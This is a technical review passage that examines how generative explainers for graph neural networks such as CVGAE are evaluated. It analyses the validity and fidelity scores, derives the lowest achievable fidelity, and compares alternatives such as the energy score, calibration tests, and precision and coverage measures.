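A model may also assign a class by default. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a graph network built from decision trees, so a person can read its rules directly. When trained to separate houses from cycles, the network learned to detect only houses and classified every other graph as a cycle. It never checks for a cycle, even though the cycle is the ground-truth explanation for that class. This is firmer evidence than an explainer's output, because nobody has to infer the rule.

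The TR3 classifier may do something similar, since it labelled many kinds of cut-out subgraphs "cycle". If "cycle" is its default, bare cycles already receive a high probability, and completing them can't raise it much. Suppose the three classes are equally common and bare cycles have an importance of 1. Bare houses and cranes must then average about 0.16 to give the overall average of 0.438. If CVGAE left the cycles unchanged, its validity of 0.165 would correspond to a gain of about 0.25 on each of the other two classes. Scores for each class would show whether this happened, but Wu and colleagues report only the average.

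*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raises several problems with benchmarks for explainers, including default classes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarizes the others. A model may need only part of a motif, so an explainer that returns just that part looks worse than it is. A trivial method, such as selecting the nearest neighbours, may find the motif without using the model, and a poorly trained model may not have learned the motif at all.

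Most of these problems matter less for validity than for grading explainers. Validity involves no explainer, so trivial methods can't distort it. The generator receives the whole motif, which includes any part the model relies on. The classifiers are also unlikely to be poorly trained, since they are right 95.8 and 98.2 percent of the time. The default class and the unintended shortcut are still possible problems, because high accuracy doesn't rule out either.

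Faber and colleagues still supported using ground truth, despite their paper's title. According to Chaszczewicz, they considered removal tests even less reliable than comparison with ground truth. For example, if a class requires motif A or motif B and a graph contains both, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both look unimportant. They recommended synthetic data designed to avoid the known problems, and built three benchmarks.

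### Evidence that models do use it

Some experiments support the assumption. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tests the importance of edges by removing them and retraining the network on what is left. On datasets including BA-2Motifs and a version of the MNIST digits, it compares explainers with a ranking that puts the ground-truth edges first and one that puts them last. The ground-truth edges carried crucial information, which supports Wu and colleagues' claim that the subgraphs are informative. The result is weaker evidence about the original classifier, because a retrained network can learn to use different features.

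Wu and colleagues' case study gives more direct evidence, though it covers only three TR3 graphs. When they included more of the motif's edges in the explanation, the average probability on the surrogates rose. The classifier therefore seems to respond to something that comes with those edges, which could be the motif's shape or the number of edges. The encoder's access to the full graph makes the result harder to interpret.

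*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that even when the data contain a single correct explanation, a trained network's predictions may have an entirely different basis, so researchers shouldn't use the ground truth to judge explanations of that network. The same objection applies to a generator's validity score, since the score depends on the same network.

### Benchmarks with a known rule

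Newer benchmarks deal with part of the problem. In MUTAG, an older dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, researchers often treat a nitro group as the ground truth. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) points out that experimental labels like these may depend on subtler factors, which leaves the explanation uncertain. B-XAIC instead offers 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks in which the reason for each label is known, but a network trained on the data can still learn a shortcut.

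In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network detects one chemical pattern and nothing else. An earlier benchmark had used hard-coded classifiers on abstract synthetic graphs, while WOMBAT uses real molecules. Each network made no errors on the molecules that contained its pattern or on more than five million molecules without it, so any mismatch between an explanation and the pattern must come from the explainer.

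Such mismatches were common. Matuszek and colleagues built each network with two different final steps that give the same classifications. With one final step, Integrated Gradients ranked every pattern atom above every atom outside the pattern, in all the molecules tested, for 11 of the 14 patterns. With the other, it did so for only one pattern. This weakens the evidence from BA2Motif a little, because Fontanesi and colleagues relied partly on Integrated Gradients to infer what their networks had learned. However, a second explainer supported the same conclusion about the recursive network, and the difference in average degree is a property of the data that doesn't depend on any explainer.

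Hand-built networks would remove the doubt about what the target model uses, but they can't simply replace the classifiers in a validity test. A WOMBAT network outputs 1 whenever its pattern is present, with or without the rest of the molecule. The bare pattern has the same importance as the full molecule, so the gap is zero and no generator can get a positive validity score. To be useful in a validity test, a hand-built network would also have to fail on isolated patterns in a known way, as the TR3 classifier fails on a bare house.

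## What does the fidelity score measure, and how low can it go?

Fidelity avoids the doubts about ground truth that complicate validity, because it starts from random subgraphs instead of ground-truth explanations. Wu and colleagues define it as:

FID = E_G E_{G_s} E_y |f_y(G) − E_{G_s*}[f_y(G_s*)]|²

The inner expectation averages the probability of class y over the surrogates, and the outer expectations combine the squared differences over classes, random subgraphs and graphs.

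Suppose the target model gives a TR3 graph probabilities of 0.98 for "house", 0.01 for "cycle" and 0.01 for "crane", while its average predictions on the surrogates are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The differences are 0.28, −0.19 and −0.09. Their squares add up to 0.123, or 0.041 per class.

Fidelity also penalises overshooting, which validity can reward. If the original graph received 0.70, an average of 0.95 on the surrogates is as large an error as an average of 0.45.

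### Where the score comes from

Wu and colleagues took the score from Frye and colleagues, who needed a way to check their generator for tables. The Shapley values they computed depend on a model's average prediction given only some features of a row. For a set S of known features, this average is:

v_y(S) = E[f_y(x′) | x_S]

Here x_S holds the known values, and x′ ranges over complete rows that share them. In most datasets nobody can observe this average, because too few rows share exactly the same values. But the model's prediction on the row that supplied the known values is easy to obtain. Frye and colleagues therefore scored an estimate v̂ by its squared distance from that prediction:

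MSE = E_x E_S E_y |f_y(x) − v̂_y(S)|²

They also used this score to choose the generator's settings, keeping the ones with the lowest error on held-out data.

Frye and colleagues draw the set of known features, S, with the weights from the Shapley formula, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! for n features, which make every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. With ten features, one draw in ten contains no known features and one in ten contains nine. Wu and colleagues replaced these partial inputs with random subgraphs, and their definition doesn't specify the size. A subgraph with nearly all the edges leaves little to guess, while one with few edges may leave the class undecided, so two researchers who chose different sizes could give the same generator very different scores.

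Random subgraphs also differ from the ones the generator completes when DSE evaluates an explainer. A good explainer may return most of a house in one connected piece, while randomly chosen edges are scattered across the graph. A generator could do well on one kind of subgraph and badly on the other.

### Why zero is usually out of reach

Frye and colleagues point out that an error of zero is impossible because the partial input does not fully determine the model's prediction. A short derivation gives the lowest possible score. For one class, let p be the model's prediction on the original graph and g its mean prediction on the generator's surrogates. Let m be the true average prediction over all real graphs that could have produced the subgraph, each weighted by how likely it is. The gap between p and g splits in two:

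p − g = (p − m) + (m − g)

Squaring this and averaging over the graphs that could have produced the subgraph gives three terms:

E[(p − g)² | G_s] = E[(p − m)² | G_s] + 2(m − g) E[p − m | G_s] + (m − g)²

Once the subgraph is fixed, m and g are fixed too, so only p varies. Since p averages out to m, the middle term is zero, which leaves:

E[(p − g)² | G_s] = Var(p | G_s) + (m − g)²

The variance measures how much the model's prediction differs among real graphs that share this subgraph. It doesn't involve the generator, so improving the generator can't reduce it. Its average over subgraphs is the fidelity floor. The remaining term, (m − g)², is the squared error of the generator's mean prediction.

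The supplement to *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) derives the same split for whole lists of predictions at once. It uses squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences over all outputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee wanted to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature, so they had to decide what the model should predict when some features are missing. The derivation supports using the conditional average m, because no other prediction based on the known features stays closer to the full model.

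The lowest possible score depends on the target model as well as the data. If a model gave every graph the same prediction, the variance would be zero and every generator would get a perfect score, even one that added edges at random. A score of 0.1 can therefore be excellent for one classifier and poor for another. When generators are compared on the same classifier, dataset and subgraphs, the lowest possible score is the same for all of them, so the difference between two scores is a difference in generator error.

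The derivation assumes that g depends only on the subgraph. CVGAE violates this assumption because its encoder also receives the full graph. Its mean prediction can rise and fall with p among graphs that share a subgraph, so the middle term need not be zero and can be negative. The floor therefore applies only to generators that use the subgraph alone, and CVGAE could in principle score below it.

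### An example with two possible classes

Suppose a subgraph from TR3 leaves an 80 percent chance that the full graph contains a house and a 20 percent chance that it contains a cycle. Suppose also that the target model always gives the right class a probability of 1. The true average prediction is then 0.8 for "house" and 0.2 for "cycle".

A generator that adds houses and cycles in these proportions gets the mean prediction exactly right. When the original graph contains a house, the squared differences are (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. When it contains a cycle, they are (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32, which is the floor. (Averaging over the two classes instead of adding them up would halve all these numbers.)

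A generator that always completes the subgraph to a house scores 0 four times out of five and 2 the rest of the time, so its expected score is 0.40. The table also includes two worse generators.

| What the generator adds | Mean prediction for "house" | Floor | Generator error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 80%, cycle 20% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always a house | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
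| House 50%, cycle 50% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Always a cycle | 0 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

Always adding a house worsens the score by only 0.08, even though a generator that does this never produces one of the two possible classes. A researcher who saw the score of 0.40 without knowing the lowest possible score could not tell whether the generator was nearly perfect or mostly wrong.

The penalty is small partly because the score squares the differences. Covert and colleagues derive a similar split for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions using logarithms, and the conditional average is again the best prediction. In this example, the floor would be about 0.50 with natural logarithms, but a generator that always adds a house would get an infinite score, because it assigns zero probability to something that happens a fifth of the time.

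The scores in the table also apply only when the generator produces very many surrogates. With only a few, the average on the surrogates is noisy, and the noise adds to the score. For a perfect generator that draws N surrogates, the expected score is the floor multiplied by (1 + 1/N). With 50 surrogates, the number Wu and colleagues drew for the film review, the score rises only from 0.32 to 0.326. With four, the perfect generator scores the same as the one that always adds a house, and with one it scores worse, at 0.64.

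If the generator could use the full graph, it could score far below 0.32. For example, if it restored the correct class in 95 percent of the surrogates, the squared differences would sum to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The subgraph would be no more informative than before, so the low score would come entirely from the generator's access to the full graph.

### A dataset where the floor is known

Frye and colleagues could compute the floor for one of their datasets, a record of people's drug use. Their target model, a random forest, used ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a person had taken ecstasy or mushrooms, to predict whether the person had ever taken LSD, and it was right 82.2 percent of the time. Because there were only ten such features, many people had the same values for any few of them, so the researchers could average the model's predictions over real people instead of estimating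 the average.

They compared this optimum with splicing in answers from random people, with their generative model, and with direct regression, in which a network predicts the average without completing any rows. The last two columns of the table come from subtracting the floor of 0.0436 and taking the square root of the remainder, which gives the typical error in the estimated average.

| Method | MSE | MSE minus floor | Typical error |
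|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 0.0634 | 0.0198 | 0.14 |
| Generative model | 0.0536 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Direct regression | 0.0441 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Best possible | 0.0436 | 0 | 0 |

By raw score, the generative model is only 15 percent better than splicing, and direct regression is 18 percent better than the generative model. Subtracting the floor leaves the generative model with about half the squared error of splicing, and direct regression with about a twentieth of the generative model's. The twentieth is rough, because the regression's error above the floor is only 0.0005 and its score varied by about 0.0002 between repeated runs. But the regression network clearly came close to the optimum. The generative model did not, and its estimated averages were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

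The regression network had an advantage because it was trained to minimise this score for this target model. The generative model learned the data distribution without using the target model, and the score affected only the choice of its settings.

The floor may be slightly too low. For their Shapley values, Frye and colleagues sampled matching people from the test set, and they don't mention excluding the person under study. If they computed the best possible score the same way, someone with an unusual combination of answers was matched mostly with themselves, which makes the prediction look easier than it is. Correcting this would raise the floor a little and reduce all three errors by the same amount.

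### Two drawbacks

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) uses the score to compare methods on real datasets. One drawback it names is that the lowest possible score is usually unknown, so researchers can rank methods but can't tell how close any of them is to the optimum. The drug data are an exception because they have so few possible rows.

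On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, three regression methods of increasing flexibility tied at 0.126, two methods that assume Gaussian data or Gaussian dependence scored 0.127, and a variational autoencoder scored 0.128. The scores alone don't show whether all six methods were close to the lowest achievable score, with almost nothing left to improve, or whether a much lower score was possible and all six missed the same pattern in the data.

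The second drawback is that the score evaluates the estimated average predictions, not the Shapley values calculated from them. A feature's Shapley value combines differences of the form v(S with the feature) − v(S). Such a difference is still correct if both averages are 0.1 too high, but it is off by 0.2 if one is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. The squared errors are the same in both cases, so the score is too. Olsen and colleagues add that errors for different feature sets may also cancel in the full formula, though in their simulations, methods with low scores mostly had accurate Shapley values too.

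DSE doesn't compute Shapley values, but a similar problem arises when it ranks explanations. A generator that raises the importance of every explanation by 0.1 leaves the ranking unchanged, while one that raises only the bad explanations by 0.1 may reverse it. Both generators could have the same fidelity.

Olsen and colleagues also weighted the partial inputs differently from Frye and colleagues, giving equal weight to every feature set except the empty and complete ones. With ten features, about 66 percent of these sets contain four, five or six features, compared with 30 percent of draws under the Shapley weights. The lowest possible score depends on the weighting, so two scores for the same model and dataset are comparable only if the researchers used the same weights.

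Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) also describe both drawbacks in their paper on *shapr*, software for computing Shapley values. The software still reports the score with its explanations, and they consider it a "decent evaluation metric". That seems reasonable for their purpose, because someone choosing between methods on a single dataset mainly needs a ranking.

### Putting a limit on an unknown floor

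When the floor is unknown, other methods' scores can still put an upper limit on it. Any method that uses only the partial input must score at or above the floor, apart from sampling noise, so the lowest such score is an upper limit. The gap between a generator's score and that lowest score is then a lower limit on the generator's own error.

Frye and colleagues' remaining datasets allow this calculation, although they don't make it themselves. They scored the same three methods on abalone measurements, census records and images of handwritten digits:

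| Dataset | Splicing | Generative model | Direct regression | Least possible error of the generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | 0.0093 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | 0.0050 |
| Digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | 0.0136 |

On the digits, more than half of the generative model's score must be its own error, because the regression network reached 0.0121 from the same kind of partial input. On the census data, at least a sixth of the score is error, but the true share could be much larger if the regression network's score was also far above the lowest achievable score.

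Olsen and colleagues' results for red wines give a similar limit. Their variational autoencoder, which extends the one by Frye and colleagues, scored 0.093, while separate random forests for each feature set scored 0.071. So at least about a quarter of the autoencoder's score was avoidable.

A better regression method gives a tighter limit. Training a separate model for every feature set is often accurate but slow, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this repeated training by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons and only slightly worse than the best in the others. In a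 simulation with eight features, it outperformed the generative methods when the features were strongly correlated.

TabPFN works on tables, so researchers can't apply it directly to TR3. But they could train a graph network to predict the target model's output from random subgraphs, and use its score on new graphs as an upper limit on the floor. TR3 suits this method because the program that built it can generate as much training data as needed. The network must receive only the subgraph, because with the full graph it could copy the target model's prediction, and its score couldn't be used to bound the floor.

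### The scores of the four generators

Wu and colleagues report fidelity for CVGAE and the three simpler generators on all three datasets, averaged over five runs:

| Generator | TR3 | MNIST superpixels | Graph-SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.794 | 1.325 | 0.060 |
| VGAE | 0.754 | 1.501 | 0.078 |
| ARGVA | 0.726 | 1.306 | 0.079 |
| CVGAE | 0.598 | 0.910 | 0.057 |

CVGAE has the lowest score on each dataset, which Wu and colleagues take as support for its design. The ranking is clear on TR3 and MNIST superpixels, but the size of the scores is harder to interpret, partly because the meaning of E_y is unclear.

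The printed values can't be averages over classes, although the symbol E_y normally stands for such an average and Frye and colleagues draw the class at random, with equal probabilities. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so an average of their squared differences is also at most 1, but three of the four scores on MNIST superpixels are above 1.

A sum over classes can be larger. If p and q are two lists of class probabilities, the sum of their squared differences is:

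Σ_y (p_y − q_y)² = Σ_y p_y² + Σ_y q_y² − 2 Σ_y p_y q_y

The first two sums are at most 1 each, and the third can't be negative, so the total is at most 2. All twelve values fit within this limit. An equal-weight average over K classes can't exceed 2/K, which is 0.667 for the three classes of TR3 and 0.2 for the ten digits. Three of the TR3 scores and all four MNIST scores exceed these limits. Wu and colleagues therefore almost certainly summed the squared differences rather than averaging them, unless they used the model's raw outputs instead of probabilities. The text describes the score in terms of prediction probabilities, which makes a sum more likely.

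### Comparison with a constant prediction

If the scores are sums, they can be compared with a very simple baseline. Imagine replacing the generator's mean prediction with 1/K for every class, whatever the subgraph. This constant requires no generator and no information about the graph. Its score for one graph is:

Σ_y (p_y − 1/K)² = Σ_y p_y² − 1/K ≤ 1 − 1/K

It reaches the upper limit when the target model gives one class a probability of 1, and scores lower when the model is less certain. This limit is 0.667 for TR3, 0.9 for MNIST superpixels and 0.5 for Graph-SST2, which has two sentiment classes.

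On MNIST superpixels, CVGAE scores 0.910, which is no better than the constant's score of at most 0.9. If the digits are about equally common, a generator that ignored the subgraph and returned a randomly chosen digit from the dataset would do about as well. The other three generators do much worse than the constant. A score can exceed 1 only if the model's mean prediction on the surrogates often favours the wrong digit. For VGAE, the formula for the sum implies that the favoured digit received an average probability of at least 0.50, and the high score means it was usually the wrong digit.

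Missing information can't account for these scores. The lowest achievable score for a generator that sees only the subgraph is at most 1 − 1/K, because the generator can predict the overall class frequencies even without using the subgraph. CVGAE's encoder also receives the full graph, so CVGAE could in principle score close to zero.

Frye and colleagues' results for digit images suggest that a lower score is possible. Their scores are averages, so if their classifier distinguished all ten digits, the equivalent sums are ten times as large. Their generative model would score 0.257 and even splicing 0.448, both well below 0.9. The comparison is loose because they used a different classifier and black-and-white pixels instead of superpixels. Their Shapley weights also mean that about half of the partial images contained more than half of the pixels.

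On TR3, CVGAE scores 0.598, slightly below the constant's upper limit of 0.667. Its true advantage may be smaller, because the constant scores less than 0.667 wherever the target model is uncertain. The other three generators score between 0.726 and 0.794, which is worse than the constant.

We can't tell whether 0.598 would be good for a generator that received only the subgraph, because the floor is unknown. A subgraph with only tree edges gives no information about the class and has a floor of about 0.667, while one that contains the whole motif has a floor near zero. If nine in ten random subgraphs gave no information about the class and the rest determined it, the floor would be 0.60, and 0.598 would be about as good as possible. If only one in ten gave no information, the floor would be 0.067, and almost all of the score would be avoidable error. Wu and colleagues could have narrowed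 the range of possible floors by reporting how many edges their random subgraphs keep.

The parts of CVGAE's training affect fidelity as well as validity. Without the contrastive loss, the score rises from 0.598 to 0.643 on TR3 and from 0.910 to 1.314 on MNIST superpixels, almost as high as for random completion. Without the penalty on the discriminator's slope, the scores are 0.739 and 1.139. Too strong a penalty also makes fidelity worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that it reduces the reconstruction loss's influence, so the surrogates drift away from the original graph.

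On Graph-SST2, by contrast, every generator scores far below the constant's limit of 0.5. With two classes, scores of 0.057 to 0.079 correspond to a typical difference of 0.17 to 0.20 between the probability on the original sentence and the average on the surrogates. Random completion scores 0.060, which is only 0.003 worse than CVGAE and better than VGAE and ARGVA. It also scores better than the versions of CVGAE without the contrastive loss (0.065) and without the slope penalty (0.083).

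One likely reason is that the sentiment classifier depends little on the edges. Explanations with a fifth of the edges already received an importance of 89 to 96 percent on this dataset without any completion. If the classifier relies mostly on the words, adding edges changes its predictions little, whether or not they are the right ones. Wu and colleagues do not report the same score for the bare subgraphs, so it is unclear whether completion brought the predictions any closer to the originals.

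## Does the fidelity score show that surrogates cover the range of predictions?

Wu and colleagues describe fidelity as measuring how well the surrogates "cover the target prediction distribution". For a given subgraph, this distribution is the set of predictions the target model makes on all the real graphs containing it, and how often each occurs. But the formula averages the predictions on the surrogates before any comparison, so it discards their spread.

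Suppose a subgraph from TR3 is equally likely to come from a house graph or a cycle graph, and the target model always gives the right class a probability of 1. Generator A completes the subgraph to a clear house half the time and to a clear cycle the other half, which matches the true distribution of predictions exactly. Generator B always produces the same ambiguous graph, to which the model gives 0.5 for each class. This misses the true distribution entirely, because the model never gives 0.5 for a real graph with this subgraph.

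Both generators have a mean prediction of 0.5 for each class. The squared differences add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 whether the original graph contains a house or a cycle, so both generators score 0.5, which is also the fidelity floor in this example.

A poor score can still show that a generator has the wrong distribution, because a wrong mean implies a wrong distribution. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude from the baselines' poor scores that the baselines hardly fit the conditional distribution. But CVGAE's better scores don't show that its surrogates cover the range of predictions.

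For some purposes the average is enough, and DSE reports only an average. With this target model, A and B would both give the subgraph an importance of 0.5. But B's result depends on the model's output for an odd graph. Another classifier, equally accurate on real graphs, might give that graph 0.9 for "house", while A's average would stay at 0.5.

The spread also affects how to read a result. The importance score of 0.913 for the negative film review could mean that all 50 surrogates received about 0.91, or that about 46 received nearly 1 and four received nearly 0. In the second case, a few completions reverse the sentiment, and a researcher would want to look at them.

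### A penalty for variety

Because sampling noise adds to the score, generator A actually scores worse than B when the number of surrogates is limited. With M surrogates, the expected score is:

E[FID with M surrogates] = FID with unlimited surrogates + (1/M) Σ_y Var[f_y(G_s*)]

A's variance is 0.25 for each of the two classes, so its expected score is 0.5 + 0.5/M. That is 1.0 with one surrogate, 0.625 with four and 0.51 with 50. B's predictions never vary, so it scores 0.5 every time. Even a biased version of B can beat A. If the model gave the ambiguous graph 0.55 for "house" and 0.45 for "cycle", this version of B would score 0.505, which is better than A's 0.51 with 50 surrogates.

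In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) observed the same effect with single draws. They trained generators to reconstruct images from indirect measurements, then added a training loss that widened the range of reconstructions by 15 to 58 percent. The accuracy of single reconstructions fell by 0.35 to 1.9 decibels on a scale based on squared error. The accuracy of the average reconstruction didn't change on two of the three tasks and fell by 0.8 decibels on the third, so most of the apparent drop in accuracy came from the added variety.

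Wu and colleagues don't say how many surrogates they used for their fidelity scores. With 50, the penalty would be below 0.02 on every dataset, far too small to explain CVGAE's lead on TR3 or MNIST superpixels. On Graph-SST2, the penalty could reach 0.01, but CVGAE leads random completion by only 0.003, so a difference in variety could have produced that ranking. Averaging over five runs doesn't remove the penalty, because it affects every run.

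A researcher can correct for it without generating more surrogates by subtracting s_y²/M for each class, where s_y² is the sample variance of the predictions (with M − 1 in the denominator). A and B then tie again, so the corrected score still can't distinguish them.

### The energy score

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Fidelity is proper but not strictly proper, since B ties with the true distribution.

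The energy score is strictly proper. *ESP*, a paper on training robots, uses it because it requires only samples from the generator and no formula for their probability. *ESP* (2026) defines it as:

ES(Q, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β, with 0 < β < 2

To apply it here, let y be the list of class probabilities for the original graph, and X and X′ the lists for two independently drawn surrogates. The first term measures how far the surrogates' predictions are from the original prediction. The second lowers the score when the surrogates' predictions differ from each other, and a lower score is better.

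With β = 1, the distance between a fully confident prediction of "house" and a fully confident prediction of "cycle" is √2, about 1.41. Half of A's surrogates match the original and half are 1.41 away, so the first term is 0.71. Two surrogates drawn at random from A also differ half the time, which makes the second term 0.35 and the score 0.71 − 0.35, or about 0.35. B's prediction is always 0.71 away from the original and never varies, so its second term is zero and it scores 0.71.

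The energy score reduces to fidelity when β = 2. Its first term is then the squared error of the surrogates' mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions. The second term subtracts that variance, leaving only the squared error of the mean. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025), which trains an image generator with the energy score, excludes β = 2 from the range in which the score is strictly proper for this reason.

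The two terms also provide a quick check. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) points out that when the distribution is right, the average distance to the observation must equal the average distance between samples. Both averages are 0.71 for A, while for B they are 0.71 and 0. Equality alone doesn't prove that the distribution is right.

The energy score has its own penalty for variety if the average distance between surrogates includes each surrogate's zero distance to itself. A would then score 0.44 with four surrogates instead of 0.35. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) uses a "fair" version that removes this bias:

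ES_fair = (1/M) Σ_m ‖x_m − y‖ − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ_m Σ_j ‖x_m − x_j‖

It requires at least two surrogates per subgraph. Wu and colleagues could calculate it from the predictions they already averaged for fidelity. Like fidelity, it usually has an unknown floor. Published values are not always on the same scale; for example, Remy and colleagues use a formula that doubles the score.

Researchers who study how to fill in missing table entries have already moved from squared error to the energy score. *Imputation Scores* (2021) observed that squared error gives the top rank to methods that fill each gap with the conditional mean. In *How to rank imputation methods?*, Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025) link this to the popularity of missForest, which predicts such means well but distorts the data distribution. They instead hide known values, fill each gap 50 times and use the energy score to compare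 the 50 draws with the hidden value. A method that can produce only one answer repeats it 50 times and receives a low score, as B does.

In their simulations, this score usually ranked methods in about the same order as a comparison with the complete data, but the two rankings differed greatly in an example where every method performed poorly. Näf and colleagues explain that a proper score guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first, not that the others are in the right order. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) adds that the score can take a long time to compute and that the score and its software both have flaws.

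The same limitation appears in the TR3 example. A generator that always adds a house has an energy score of 0.71, the same as B, although its mean prediction is completely wrong. Fidelity separates them, at 1.0 and 0.5. Since DSE depends on the mean, it makes sense to report both scores.

The energy score may also respond only weakly to a wrong spread. Remy and colleagues found in a simple Gaussian model that it changes little with the spread when the mean is biased. Image generators they tuned with it stayed overconfident on two of three tasks. That result comes from training, where the optimization may also have failed, but a score that barely changes with the spread would make differences between generators harder to detect as well.

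### Calibration

If the surrogates follow the right distribution, the original graph should look like one more draw from it, so its prediction should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the surrogates' predictions. The probability integral transform provides a test of this. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a histogram of the transform's values to check forecasts, including forecasts of wind speed.

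For one class, let p be the prediction on the original and q_1, …, q_M the predictions on the surrogates. A version based on ranks is:

u = [number of q_j below p + V × (1 + number of q_j equal to p)] / (M + 1)

V is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, which are common when a classifier is nearly certain. Over many graphs, the values of u should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, the surrogates vary too little, and if they pile up in the middle, the surrogates vary too much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of values below any point. With many surrogates, the distance is 0 for generator A and 0.5 for B, whose values of u all lie near 0 or 1.

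A calibration test can miss serious failures. A generator that ignores the subgraph and returns a random graph from the dataset passes the test, because the original is also a random graph from the dataset. Errors on different inputs can also cancel. Remy and colleagues give an example in which a region that should contain the truth half the time contains it 70 percent of the time for one input and 30 percent for another, which averages to 50 percent.

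Their solution starts from a test that also works with several classes. To apply it to predictions, one would choose a reference point and find the share of surrogates whose predictions are closer to that point than the original's prediction is. These shares should again be spread evenly. Remy and colleagues repeat the test with many sets of reference points, which change from one input to another, and measure the error separately for each set. In their example, a second set gives 60 and 40 percent, which also average 50. Using the first set for one input and the second for the other gives (70 + 40)/2 = 55 percent, which reveals the error.

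They proved that a perfect result on all suitable sets implies the right distribution. But the proof assumes continuous distributions, and a graph with a fixed number of nodes has only finitely many completions, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to DSE.

### A calibration check on heart signals

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a calibration check to a generator used for explanations. GRAIL explains classifiers of time series, such as heartbeat recordings. It divides the signal into regions and measures how the prediction changes when a generator replaces some of them. The default generator is a Gaussian process, which provides a mean curve for each region and a covariance that describes how real curves should vary around it.

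To check the generator, the researchers took real regions, subtracted the predicted mean and rescaled the remainder by the predicted covariance. If the generator were calibrated, the results would follow a standard normal distribution, and their probability integral transform would be uniform. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances from uniform were large:

| Data | Regions | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
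| Heart signals | Marked by cardiologists | 0.233 |
| Heart signals | Found automatically | 0.269 |
| Synthetic signals | Known from construction | 0.387 |
| Synthetic signals | Found automatically | 0.397 |

A distance of 0.233 means the observed share of values differs from the expected share by 23 percentage points at some point on the scale. Each result comes from only 20 signals. With 20 independent values, even a calibrated generator would exceed a distance of about 0.29 one time in twenty, so the heart results alone could be due to chance. But each region contains many time steps, so the number of values was probably much larger. The distances also don't show whether the generator varies too much or too little.

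GRAIL nevertheless had the best faithfulness scores on both kinds of data, 0.872 on the synthetic signals and 0.828 on the heart signals. Faithfulness is the correlation between the importance assigned to each part and the change in the model's output when the generator replaces that part. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness metrics cannot certify a generative model". This seems right, since the same generator helps to produce both the explanation and its score.

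Their results also show why calibration shouldn't be the only check. When the researchers switched from marked to automatically found regions in the heart signals, the distance rose only from 0.233 to 0.269, but the average log-density of the real signals under the generator fell from −12.4 to −67.0, a much clearer sign of a poor fit.

GRAIL's check tests the signal rather than the classifier's predictions. A generator could get irrelevant details of the signal wrong and still produce the right range of predictions. The check also requires an explicit probability density, so Menadjiev and colleagues couldn't apply it to the two neural generators they tried. The version based on ranks of predictions avoids both problems and would work for CVGAE.

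### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Another group of measures, common in research on image generation, compares a set of generated items with a set of real ones. Applied to predictions, they require N real predictions p_i and M surrogate predictions q_j. Around each real prediction, draw a ball B(p_i) that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, and do the same around each surrogate prediction among the surrogates. The measures are:

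- Precision = the share of q_j that lie in at least one ball B(p_i)
- Recall = the share of p_i that lie in at least one ball B(q_j)
- Density = (1/(kM)) × the number of pairs in which q_j lies in B(p_i)
- Coverage = the share of balls B(p_i) that contain at least one q_j

Precision and density measure whether the surrogates' predictions resemble real ones, while recall and coverage measure whether they span the whole range of real predictions. Wu and colleagues' description of fidelity suggests that it measures the latter. The table compares four generators on the TR3 example, assuming very many surrogates.

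| What the generator adds | Fidelity | Energy score | Distance from uniform | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 50%, cycle 50% (A) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the ambiguous graph (B) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| House 95%, cycle 5% | 0.905 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Always a house | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |

The generator that adds a house 95 percent of the time has perfect precision and coverage, because a single cycle among its surrogates is enough to cover the cycles. But it would give "house" an importance of 0.95 instead of 0.5. Coverage can therefore show that a class is missing but not that the proportions are right.

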